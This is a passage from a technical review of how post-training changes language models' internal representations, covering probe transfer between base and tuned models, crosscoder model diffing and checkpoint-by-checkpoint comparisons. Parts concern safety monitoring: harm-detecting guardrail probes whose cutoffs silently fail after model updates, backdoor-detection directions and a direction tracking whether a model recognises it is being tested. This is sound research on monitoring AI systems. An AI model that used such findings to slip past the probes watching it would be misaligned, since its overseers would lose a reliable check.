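| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | +0.017 | 35.1° | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | +0.027 | 31.2° | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | +0.006 | 30.5° | 17.1° |

The transferred probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, even where the safety direction had rotated by 35 degrees. This was partly because the successors' activations separated the two kinds of prompt slightly better, which helped offset what the probes lost in transfer. A probe refitted on the tuned Llama scored 0.948, which was 0.040 higher than the base model's probe scored on the base model. The transferred probe scored 0.023 lower than the refitted one, so its net gain was the 0.017 shown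 in the table. Refitted probes outscored transferred ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033.

Rotations of this size should lower a probe's performance only slightly, as the vector example shows. For the distilled Llama, a 35-degree rotation should lower the refitted probe's AUC of 0.930 to about 0.89, and the transferred probe scored 0.897. In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88–98% of the separation between classes, more than the 82–86% expected from the cosines. Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. This is possible because a trained probe's weights usually don't point exactly from one average to the other. The evidence for this is weak, since it rests on four models and the instruction-tuned successors showed no consistent pattern.

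Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt started with "How". Under distillation, most of them rotated by amounts similar to the safety direction, so a rotated safety direction doesn't by itself show that training targeted safety.

Tsatsos found an angle of 24 degrees, or a cosine of 0.91, between the directions in the base and instruct versions of Llama. Du and colleagues found a very low cosine for refusal in the same two models, although they also compared harmful with harmless prompts. The studies used different prompts, token positions and scaling, and Tsatsos always compared the same layer. Some of the low similarity may therefore come from how Du and colleagues chose and measured the direction.

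Tsatsos repeated the test on prompts from OR-Bench, another safety benchmark, without retraining the probes. The change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. However, the Llama probe scored only 0.669 on the base model, compared with 0.640 for a classifier that used only the prompt's text. A probe that mostly detects alarming words could transfer well even if tuning had changed how the model represents harm. Refitting also raised AUC by about 0.06 in the tuned Llama and Qwen2.5-14B models, more than it did on XSTest.

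### The ranking can survive while the scores shift

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found large shifts of the kind that AUC can't detect. They trained probes for harmful prompts on six base models and set each probe's cutoff so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the probe and cutoff unchanged to the instruct version:

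| Matched pair | Increase in harmless prompts flagged | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 17.4-fold | −0.006 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.8-fold | +0.001 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.1-fold | +0.004 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.4-fold | +0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2-fold | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6-fold | +0.004 |

The probes flagged about 1% of harmless prompts in both the Mistral and Llama base models, so the difference between the tuned models appeared during tuning. The two networks are so similar in design that their tuning recipes are a more likely cause than architecture. Someone who applied the probes only to the tuned models would miss this and could conclude that Mistral represents harmless prompts very differently from Llama. Scores can also shift without post-training. Applying the Llama 3 8B probe to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of harmless prompts flagged 3.2-fold.

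This may also explain a result that seems to conflict with successful transfer. Shire and Kim cite work by Das and Fioretto, who applied probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B to its instruct version and found lower accuracy at most layers. Accuracy depends on the cutoff, so it can fall even when the probe still ranks examples well. Das and Fioretto also studied privacy, where Duan's probes were most fragile.

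### Transfer between model families

A researcher usually can't apply a probe trained on one model family directly to another. The activations may have different widths, and even when the widths match, the same coordinate can represent unrelated things in two separately trained networks. Alpman and Altun (2026) therefore added an alignment step in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*. They studied six tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which gave 30 source-target pairs.

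For each combination, they ran 600 neutral sentences through both models and saved the activations at a point 60% of the way through each network. After subtracting the averages, they had matrices $A$ for the source and $B$ for the target, with one row per sentence. They then fitted the Procrustes rotation $R$, so that $AR \approx B$, and used it to convert the source probe's weights $w_A$ into weights for the target:

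$$w_B = R^\top w_A$$

This step uses no labels and only the 600 neutral sentences, so the rotation contains no information about the property that the probe detects.

The probes transferred well when the label depended only on the prompt. In the first four models tested, probes based on differences between averages had an AUC of 0.97 on XSTest, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the target model. For distinguishing hard from easy math problems, the AUCs were 0.78 and 0.79. The gap was larger for truthfulness (0.82 against 0.87) and for predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user (0.71 against 0.78). Part of the last gap arose because the models gave in on different questions, so the correct labels differed.

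Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks. These reproduced the target's activations on neutral sentences more accurately than the rotation, with cosine similarities of 0.66–0.71 against 0.60. But the probes transferred less well through them, with a median AUC of 0.81–0.85 against 0.88. The rotation still gave the best transfer when the researchers increased the number of sentences to 20,000, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

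Their explanation is that a flexible map can fit neutral text well while distorting directions that matter for the probe. Suppose that two models' activations match exactly after a rotation, and that the sentences vary by 100 units along one direction and by 1 along another. A ridge regression with a penalty of 5 multiplies the directions by

$$\frac{100}{100+5} \approx 0.95 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1+5} \approx 0.17$$

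The overall fit is still good because the first direction accounts for 99% of the variance. But a probe that weighted both directions equally would now weight the first almost six times as heavily as the second, whereas a rotation would keep the weights equal.

The real activations had this kind of imbalance. With 20,000 sentences, a quarter of the directions held 97% of the variance in neutral text, but about 20% of the truthfulness probes' weight and 40% of the math probes' lay outside them. Ridge regression shrank weights along the lowest-variance quarter of directions about seven times as much as those along the highest-variance quarter.

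A probe can also transfer well without closely matching the direction of a probe trained on the target model. On the math problems, the converted probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the target model's probes, but kept roughly 95% of their above-chance AUC. Many directions can separate the same two groups when the activations have thousands of dimensions.

### What transfer can show about architecture

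Probes transfer between a base model and its tuned version probably more because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights than because the two share an architecture. Dingeto found that probes performed at chance when applied between models trained with different random seeds, in all six pairs tested. Similarly, Tsatsos cites a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models with hidden backdoors, in which directions for detecting the backdoor generalized between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. Successful transfer within a matched pair therefore shows that tuning kept a usable direction, but it is little evidence of whether the architecture produced that direction.

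For the same reason, a probe's failure when applied directly to another model family isn't evidence of an architecture effect. The probe could also fail between two networks with the same architecture. The drop in performance that remains after alignment is more informative, but in Alpman and Altun's study it could come from architecture, pretraining data or tuning, since all six models were tuned. It also depends on the sentences used for alignment. With the same networks, replacing the neutral sentences with unlabeled ones from the truthfulness dataset raised AUC on that task by 0.047.

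One of the six models, Qwen3.5-9B, differs more in architecture because it combines attention with layers that carry a fixed-size state, like those in Mamba. Probes from other families transferred to it at least as well as to the other models. For truthfulness, their median AUC on it was 0.852, the highest for any target. This suggests that a hybrid design need not prevent transfer, but one model can't establish a general rule. Successful transfer after alignment also doesn't show that two architectures represent a property in the same way, because the alignment step removes differences in orientation before the test.

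A fairer test would be to train several base models of each of two architectures on the same data with different random seeds, align their representations, and then transfer probes between them. If probes lost more performance when transferred between architectures than between models of the same architecture, the extra loss would be evidence of an architecture effect.

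## Feature dictionaries shared by base and tuned models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so that both share one dictionary of features. Researchers can then look for features that only one of the models uses, without having to choose and label properties in advance, as they must with a probe. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

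### How a crosscoder works

Both models read the same text. Let $a^B(x)$ and $a^T(x)$ be the base and tuned activations for one token at one layer. The crosscoder first combines them into a single list of feature strengths:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^B a^B(x) + W^T a^T(x) + b\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive strength. Feature $i$ also has a vector for each model, $d_i^B$ and $d_i^T$. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation by adding up that model's vectors, weighted by the shared strengths:

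$$\hat{a}^m(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^m + b^m, \qquad m \in \{B, T\}$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

$$\sum_{m} \|a^m(x) - \hat{a}^m(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\left(\|d_i^B\| + \|d_i^T\|\right)$$

The penalty makes every active feature costly, so the crosscoder learns to describe each pair of activations with only a few. After training, researchers compare the lengths of a feature's two vectors:

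$$r_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|d_i^T\| - \|d_i^B\|}{\max(\|d_i^T\|, \|d_i^B\|)} + 1\right)$$

A value near 0 marks a base-only feature, a value near 0.5 a shared one, and a value near 1 a tuned-only one.

Suppose one feature stands for questions and has the vector $(1, 0)$ in both models. A second feature stands for refusals and has the vector $(0, 0)$ in the base model and $(0, 1)$ in the tuned model. If a text activates them with strengths 2 and 3, the reconstructions are $(2, 0)$ for the base model and $(2, 3)$ for the tuned model. The features' relative norms are 0.5 and 1, so the first is shared and the second is tuned-only.

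The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's base and tuned vectors separately, which pushes small vectors to zero and so separates features exclusive to one model from shared ones. For example, if a feature's tuned vector has length 1, giving it a base vector of length 0.1 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty treated the two vectors as one long vector, the length would rise only to $\sqrt{1 + 0.01} \approx 1.005$.

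Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear groups according to the relative norms of their vectors in the two models. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model, and the rest were shared. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned vectors in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues called the work preliminary, and they could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

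In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated kinds of text. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to cover more texts to reduce the total error as much. They also found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, often for similar contexts, which is odd if these features are concepts that tuning added or removed.

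### Shared features that look tuned-only

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed two ways the original sparsity penalty can make a feature look unique to the tuned model when the base model has it too.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that whenever a feature is active, it contributes a vector of length $c$ to a model's activation. The crosscoder chooses a length $\hat{c}$ that minimizes $(c - \hat{c})^2 + \lambda\hat{c}$, and the solution is

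$$\hat{c} = \max\left(c - \frac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

With $\lambda = 2$, a contribution of 3 in the tuned model shrinks to 2, while a contribution of 0.9 in the base model shrinks to 0. The feature then has a relative norm of 1, even though tuning only strengthened it.

The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only and a tuned-only copy. In the earlier example, the question feature has a strength of 2 and two vectors of length 1, so its penalty is $2\lambda(1 + 1) = 4\lambda$. Two copies, each with a strength of 2 and a vector of length 1 in only one model, have a total penalty of $2\lambda + 2\lambda = 4\lambda$ and give the same reconstruction. The loss is therefore the same whether the feature is shared or split.

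Splitting a concept into two exclusive features, one per model, even reduces the number of features needed if tuning changed when the concept is active. An accurate dictionary would need three features for such a concept: one for texts where both models use it, one for texts where only the base model does, and one for texts where only the tuned model does. Two exclusive features cover all three cases with the same sparsity penalty. This could also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found near-equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models. In their simulations, concepts that the two models often used on different texts appeared as exclusive features in both.

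To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For each supposedly tuned-only feature, they take its tuned vector and find the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a set of target vectors $y(x)$:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\; d^T \!\cdot y(x)}{\|d^T\|^2 \sum_x f(x)^2}$$

Minder and colleagues do this for each model and divide the base value by the tuned value. To detect shrinkage, they use as targets the parts of the activations that the crosscoder's other features fail to reconstruct. In the shrinkage example the ratio is $0.9/3 = 0.3$, whereas a feature absent from the base model would score about 0. To detect decoupling, they use the reconstructions themselves as targets, since another feature may have supplied the missing base contribution. They count a feature as truly specific to the tuned model if the shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and the decoupling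 ratio is below 0.5.

Minder and colleagues ran the test on crosscoders for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its tuned version, and most of the tuned-only features found with the original penalty failed it. They also found 109 pairs of base-only and tuned-only features whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mainly active on different texts, which suggests that tuning changed when the model uses a concept but left the concept's direction almost the same.

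Their remedy is a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. It drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, an average of 100 per token in this experiment. A split feature now uses two of these places where a shared one uses one. Nothing pushes small base vectors to zero, either. The two rules gave very different counts from a dictionary of 73,728 features:

| Relative norm | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
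|---|---|---|
| Base-only (0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Tuned-only (0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 features passed the scaling test. Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms, and more of these passed than of the 3,176 features found with the original penalty. Many features specific to the tuned model therefore fall below the cutoff of 0.9, so the count of 134 leaves them out. BatchTopK also did better in this comparison on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

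BatchTopK is also biased toward shared features. It favors a feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over one that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models after narrow fine-tuning, such as training on a false fact. They report that existing crosscoders, including BatchTopK versions, missed the small changes behind the new behavior. They recovered these changes by adding a loss for the difference between the two models' activations and allowing only non-shared features to predict it. Finding few tuned-only features is therefore weak evidence that tuning changed little.

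### Features specific to the tuned model

The tuned-only features from BatchTopK were mostly easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, another when a user asked about the model's own experiences or emotions. Several concerned refusals but had different triggers, such as harmful instructions or stereotypes. To find these features with probes, a researcher would have needed to think of each distinction in advance.

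Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behavior. They added the tuned contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the tuned model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the tuned model's own. They took the 3,176 highest-ranked features from BatchTopK and split them in half by relative norm. Near the start of the answers, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. With the original penalty, relative norm was a poor guide to which features mattered, because the bottom half did better than the top half.

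About 40% of the 134 features were active mainly on chat template tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the tuned model's at only those tokens brought its predictions at least as close to the tuned model's as adding the top half of the features did. Much of what distinguishes the tuned model therefore seems to depend on its activations at these tokens, although some of the features may only reflect that the template's markers are unfamiliar to the base model.

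The number of tuned-only features also depends on how the conversation is formatted. In *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* (2024), Kissane and colleagues studied the same Gemma pair but labeled the turns in ordinary words, because the official template often broke the base model. They found only 265 tuned-only features among 16,384, even with the original penalty. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary both contributed to the low count.

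Even the corrected method can't show whether tuning created a feature or made an existing one active on different texts.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning versions of one model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare supervised tuning with reinforcement learning. They tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same 47,000 math problems. The supervised versions imitated worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, while the reinforcement learning versions wrote their own and were rewarded for correct final answers. Both methods improved math scores, but their effects on other tasks differed. On a commonsense test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before tuning, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after supervised tuning.

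Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of each tuned model and its base. In each pair, most features were shared. After supervised tuning, many features were nearly exclusive to the tuned model, and a smaller but noticeable number were nearly exclusive to the base model. After reinforcement learning, few features were nearly exclusive to either model. A crosscoder trained on all three versions at once showed the same contrast. The researchers conclude that supervised tuning adds many specialized features and discards old ones, whereas reinforcement learning largely preserves the base model's features.

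These results may reflect the artifacts that Minder and colleagues described, because the crosscoders used the original penalty and Shi and colleagues did not apply latent scaling. Decoupling would also produce an excess of both base-only and tuned-only features. In Gemma 2 2B, changing the sparsity rule removed nearly all the features at both extremes.

The artifacts probably don't explain the whole contrast, because the crosscoders for both kinds of tuning used the same penalty. Some difference in the activations must have produced more exclusive features after supervised tuning. But that difference could be in how strongly or how often the model uses old features, which the penalty then made look like additions and losses. The results support the claim that supervised tuning changed the middle layer more, but they are weak evidence that it created more new concepts.

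The training objective may not be the cause of the larger change, either. The learning rate for supervised tuning was 50 times higher ($5 \times 10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$), so the supervised model's weights may have moved further. Also, half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which resemble the worked solutions in the supervised data. This could have made features for that style easier to find.

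Shi and colleagues also compared checkpoints during training. The 50 most exclusive features overlapped heavily between supervised checkpoints but hardly at all between most reinforcement learning checkpoints. However, they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note that the same feature number can refer to different things in separately trained crosscoders. Without a reliable way to match the features, the overlap is hard to interpret.

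In a further experiment, they looked for features responsible for the reinforcement learning models' gains on other tasks. They selected questions that the base model got wrong and the tuned model got right, and found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were consistently more active in the tuned model. Setting these features to zero made the tuned models fail on 14–46% of the questions, while amplifying them in the base models led those models to answer 12–56% of the questions correctly.

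These effects may be smaller than they look, because the models were tested only on questions that the base models had answered wrong. Any change that randomized their answers would correct about a quarter of the four-option questions. On LogiQA, a four-option test that Shi and colleagues had not used to choose the features, amplification corrected 23–24%. On PIQA, which has two options, it corrected 28–33%, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Some gains on the original tasks are too large to be explained by random answers. Applying the same intervention to random features would help show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones.

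Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two training methods in Llama 3.1 8B and describe it as applying across architectures. But they started from the instruct version of Llama, so this experiment measures the effect of further tuning on an already tuned model. Llama and Qwen are also transformers with similar designs.

### Crosscoders for different architectures

Crosscoders can also compare models from different families, because each model has its own vectors, which can differ in width. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had tuned. They reserved parts of the dictionary for each model to find more exclusive features. In a simulation with known features, this recovered more of the exclusive ones but also produced more false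 positives. Because they chose the number of exclusive features in advance, that number can't measure how different two architectures are.

One feature found only in Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the answers more truthful. A Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority, and one in GPT-OSS controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known about the copyright behavior beforehand, which shows the advantage of a method that doesn't require researchers to choose in advance which property to study.

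All four models had gone through post-training, so the comparison has the same confound as a probing study of tuned models. Political positions and copyright refusals are also more likely to come from training data or tuning than from architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, avoided this confound by training two small models from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories, with no post-training. One was a mixture-of-experts model and the other a standard (dense) transformer. Both had five layers and the same number of active parameters per token. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. These counts depend on the choice of cutoffs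 (0.3 and 0.7) because the features' relative norms did not form three clear groups.

Chaudhari and colleagues first tried a standard crosscoder and concluded that it overstated how much the models shared, because many "shared" features had vectors in the two models with a cosine similarity near zero. But we should expect low similarity between separately trained networks, even for a concept that both represent. The final crosscoder forced a set of features to have the same vector in both models, which could make other shared concepts look exclusive to one model if the two sets of activations are not aligned.

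The study also has no baseline from dense models that differ only in random seed, so chance differences between training runs could account for the gap between 3,226 and 910.

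## Checkpoints saved after each stage of post-training

Developers apply several kinds of post-training in a row, and the stages and their order vary between developers, but most of the comparisons so far treat post-training as a single step. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages for some models whose developers released a checkpoint after each one. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before DPO, and then a final alignment stage. Differences between the tuned versions of these two models could come from the choice or order of stages, even if architecture had no effect.

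The stages can also branch. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studied 13 checkpoints descended from the Olmo 3 7B base model. One line leads to a "Think" model for reasoning and another to an "Instruct" model for conversation, while four "RL-Zero" models go straight from the base to reinforcement learning. The Instruct line starts from the Think line's supervised-tuned checkpoint and trains it on about 2.2 million more examples. The Instruct "SFT" checkpoint has therefore been through two rounds of supervised tuning, which isn't clear from its name.

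Few developers release such checkpoints. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) calls OLMo a notable exception and mentions similar sets for Instella and Llama 3.1.

### Dating a change and explaining it

Let $v_0$ be the value of some measure in the base model and $v_k$ its value after stage $k$. With $K$ stages, the tuning effect is the sum of the changes at each one:

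$$\tau = v_K - v_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v_k - v_{k-1})$$

If one term is much larger than the rest, most of the change happened at that stage. This doesn't explain what caused the change, because a new stage usually has a different objective, data, learning rate and number of training steps, and it starts from whatever the earlier stages produced.

A stage's measured effect depends on the checkpoint it starts from, because an earlier stage can leave no room for improvement. Suppose that supervised tuning and DPO would each raise a probe's accuracy from 0.80 to a ceiling of 0.95 if applied to the base model. Whichever came first would produce the whole gain, and the other would appear to have no effect.

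The same objective can also have different effects at different stages. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much Olmo 3's explanations of its answers helped predict its behavior. The score rose over post-training as a whole but fell during the Instruct models' second round of supervised tuning.

To explain a change, a researcher has to rerun a stage from the same checkpoint and alter one thing. Open models make this possible. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2's post-training with the developer's own scripts, changing little more than which intermediate checkpoints it saved.

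### Changes at supervised fine-tuning

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested whether models keep track of pairs of words. Each prompt matches several names with one-word tasks, adds distracting text, and ends with a question about which task belongs to one of the names. They then tested whether a linear probe on the last token of the question could recover the right task.

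In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised tuning and then levelled off. The model's own errors on 400 questions also changed most with supervised tuning, falling from 194 to 58, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning.

The probe's accuracy clearly leveled off after supervised tuning, but it could have risen by at most another 0.047 from there, so the plateau is weak evidence about what DPO or reinforcement learning would do to a base model. Supervised tuning also didn't create the representation, since the probe's accuracy on the base model was already far above guessing. Ravulapalli and Chadha call these comparisons observational and say that they don't isolate the effect of any objective. The numbers also come from a single model, and the paper's released files don't include the raw results.

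They also followed an Olmo 3 model trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Over 2,400 steps, the model's own accuracy on prompts with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510. The accuracy of a probe transferred from the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of refitted probes fell only to 0.792. Elsewhere the paper reports no detectable trend for a refitted probe on the same model, so it is uncertain whether decodable information was lost. Reinforcement learning lowered this model's own accuracy, whereas it had almost no effect at the end of OLMo 2's post-training. The two cases differ in starting point, reward and pretraining, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

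Probes for truth improved at a similar point in training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that, in both Olmo 3 7B and 32B, probes made fewer errors on the supervised, DPO and final versions than on the base, regardless of the number of training labels. But some improvement came before post-training. With a million labels, the probes' error rate on the 7B model fell from 0.151 to 0.105 during the second stage of base training, and was 0.111 on the released base model.

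The direction of a representation can also settle early. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction that separates test-like prompts from prompts that resemble ordinary use. For each Olmo 3 checkpoint, they averaged the difference in last-token activations over 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in wording that suggested either a test or ordinary use.

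| Cosine similarity between directions | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the supervised, DPO and Think versions | at least 0.998 | at least 0.998 |
| Between the base and post-trained versions | 0.72 | 0.83 |

These cosines correspond to angles of less than 4 degrees among the post-trained versions, and of about 44 and 34 degrees between those versions and the base model. In the earlier example with two clusters of statements, a rotation of 44 degrees would lower a transferred probe's AUC from 0.92 to 0.85, while a rotation of 4 degrees would barely change it.

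Some of the rotation may come from the prompt format. Heidari and colleagues applied each model's chat template and took activations at the last token, but the Olmo team had kept the template out of the base model's mid-training data. The later checkpoints had all trained on chats, so format is less likely to explain differences between them.

### Mid-training and reinforcement learning in two architectures

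Runwal and colleagues compared three checkpoints of each model: the released base, the base after their own mid-training, and the mid-trained model after reinforcement learning. They had no separate supervised or DPO stage. They ran the same 200 texts of each kind through every checkpoint, averaged the activations over tokens, and computed CKA at each layer. The models were two ordinary transformers and Nemotron-H, a hybrid with about 24 Mamba layers, 24 feed-forward layers and four attention layers.

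| Model | Design | Mid-trained vs. after RL, lowest CKA | Base vs. mid-trained, math prompts | Base vs. mid-trained, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | Transformer | 0.9997 | 0.63 (final layer) | 0.89 (web text, final layer) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 0.9996 | 0.78 | 0.71 (web text, layer 29) |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Attention and Mamba | 0.9993 | 0.41 (layer 48) | 0.93 (Wikipedia, final layer) |

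By this measure, mid-training accounts for nearly all the change and reinforcement learning for almost none, in both the hybrid and the two transformers. Mid-training changed Granite and Nemotron-H most on math prompts but Llama most on web text. Each model's lowest score falls in roughly the last tenth of its layers, at layer 40 of 40 in Granite, 29 of 32 in Llama and 48 of 52 in Nemotron-H.

The score of 0.41 is the lowest in the study, but it doesn't show that hybrid models are easier to change. Granite and Llama also differ from each other, and all three models had different pretraining data. Runwal and colleagues suggest that the data could explain the variation, but they had no access to it and couldn't check.

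With only 200 inputs, standard CKA tends to be too high. That bias applies to both comparisons, so it can't easily explain why one stays near 1 while the other falls to 0.41. Performance can still change substantially when the score is near 1. On 200 held-out math problems, reinforcement learning raised Llama's success rate from 43.1% to 64.6% and Nemotron-H's from 61.6% to 83.0%.

The contrast may also arise because mid-training moved the weights 370 to 580 times further than reinforcement learning did. When Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models, the weights moved about as little as before, so the small change wasn't a result of mid-training having come first. They didn't compare the two methods at equal distances, so their results don't establish whether reinforcement learning would preserve the geometry if it ran long enough to move the weights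 as far.

Another comparison kept the objective the same and changed the data. Adding science problems to the mid-training mixture barely changed how far the weights moved, but substantially changed the direction. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.52 in Granite and 0.62 in Nemotron-H. Much of what a stage does can therefore depend on the data, even when the method is the same.

### Effective rank rises and falls

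CKA shows how far a model has moved from an earlier checkpoint but not what kind of change took place. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, instead measured how many directions a model's activations use. They took the last layer's activation at the last token of many texts and found the variance $\sigma_i$ along each principal direction. If $p_i$ is that direction's share of the total variance, the effective rank, or RankMe, is

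$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Four directions with equal variance give a RankMe of 4. If one direction has 70% of the variance and the others have 10% each, RankMe falls to about 2.6. A second measure, $\alpha_{\text{ReQ}}$, describes how quickly the variances shrink from largest to smallest, assuming $\sigma_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha_{\text{ReQ}}}$. A higher value means faster shrinkage and usually a lower effective rank.

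Li and colleagues applied these measures to Tülu 3.1 8B, an open model built from the Llama 3.1 8B base. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised tuning and DPO, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Checkpoints within each stage showed the trend reversing when the training method changed, which is better evidence than one measurement at the end of each stage.

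They also offer a reason for DPO's effect. The DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example, which trains a network to tell a matching item from a mismatched one. In image models, contrastive training tends to increase the number of dimensions the representations use. They connect the lower rank after reinforcement learning to less varied answers. On a set of competition math problems, the final model did better than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256.

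Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. The data changed along with the objective, and reinforcement learning always came last, after two stages that had raised the rank. Reinforcement learning might affect a base model differently, and the RL-Zero models could be used to test that. Testing Apertus, where DPO came after reinforcement learning, would show whether the order matters.

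Two tuned models could therefore differ in effective rank simply because one recipe ended with DPO and the other with reinforcement learning.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning from the same start

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) started supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the same model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, and used the same prompts for both. For math, the supervised models imitated solutions by DeepSeek-R1, while the reinforcement learning models were rewarded for correct answers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the activations of supervised and reinforcement learning models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task.

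The comparison used random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training tasks. It measured similarity with CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are near neighbors in both models. Similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised tuning. These scores aren't comparable with those of Runwal and colleagues, because CKNNA is more sensitive to local rearrangements that ordinary CKA can average out.

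Crosscoder results from Shi and colleagues had supported the same conclusion, but their learning rate was 50 times higher for supervised tuning than for reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges for the two methods ($10^{-5}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$ for supervised tuning and $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for reinforcement learning), so learning rate is a much less likely explanation for their results. They also left out the usual KL term, so no penalty kept the reinforcement learning models close to their starting point.

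Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question with one correct answer, A, 50% of the time, another correct answer, B, 10% of the time, and wrong answers the other 40%. Removing the wrong answers while keeping the ratio of A to B gives probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. The KL divergence from the original model is $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the supervised examples all use B, a model that imitates them perfectly is equally accurate but has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning reaches the closest solution under simplified conditions, which real networks meet only approximately.

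Unlike supervised tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of bad ones. On science questions, a version that only reinforced the model's own correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning. SimPO, a preference method that used correct and incorrect answers from outside the model, behaved much like supervised tuning. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than whether the method penalizes bad answers.

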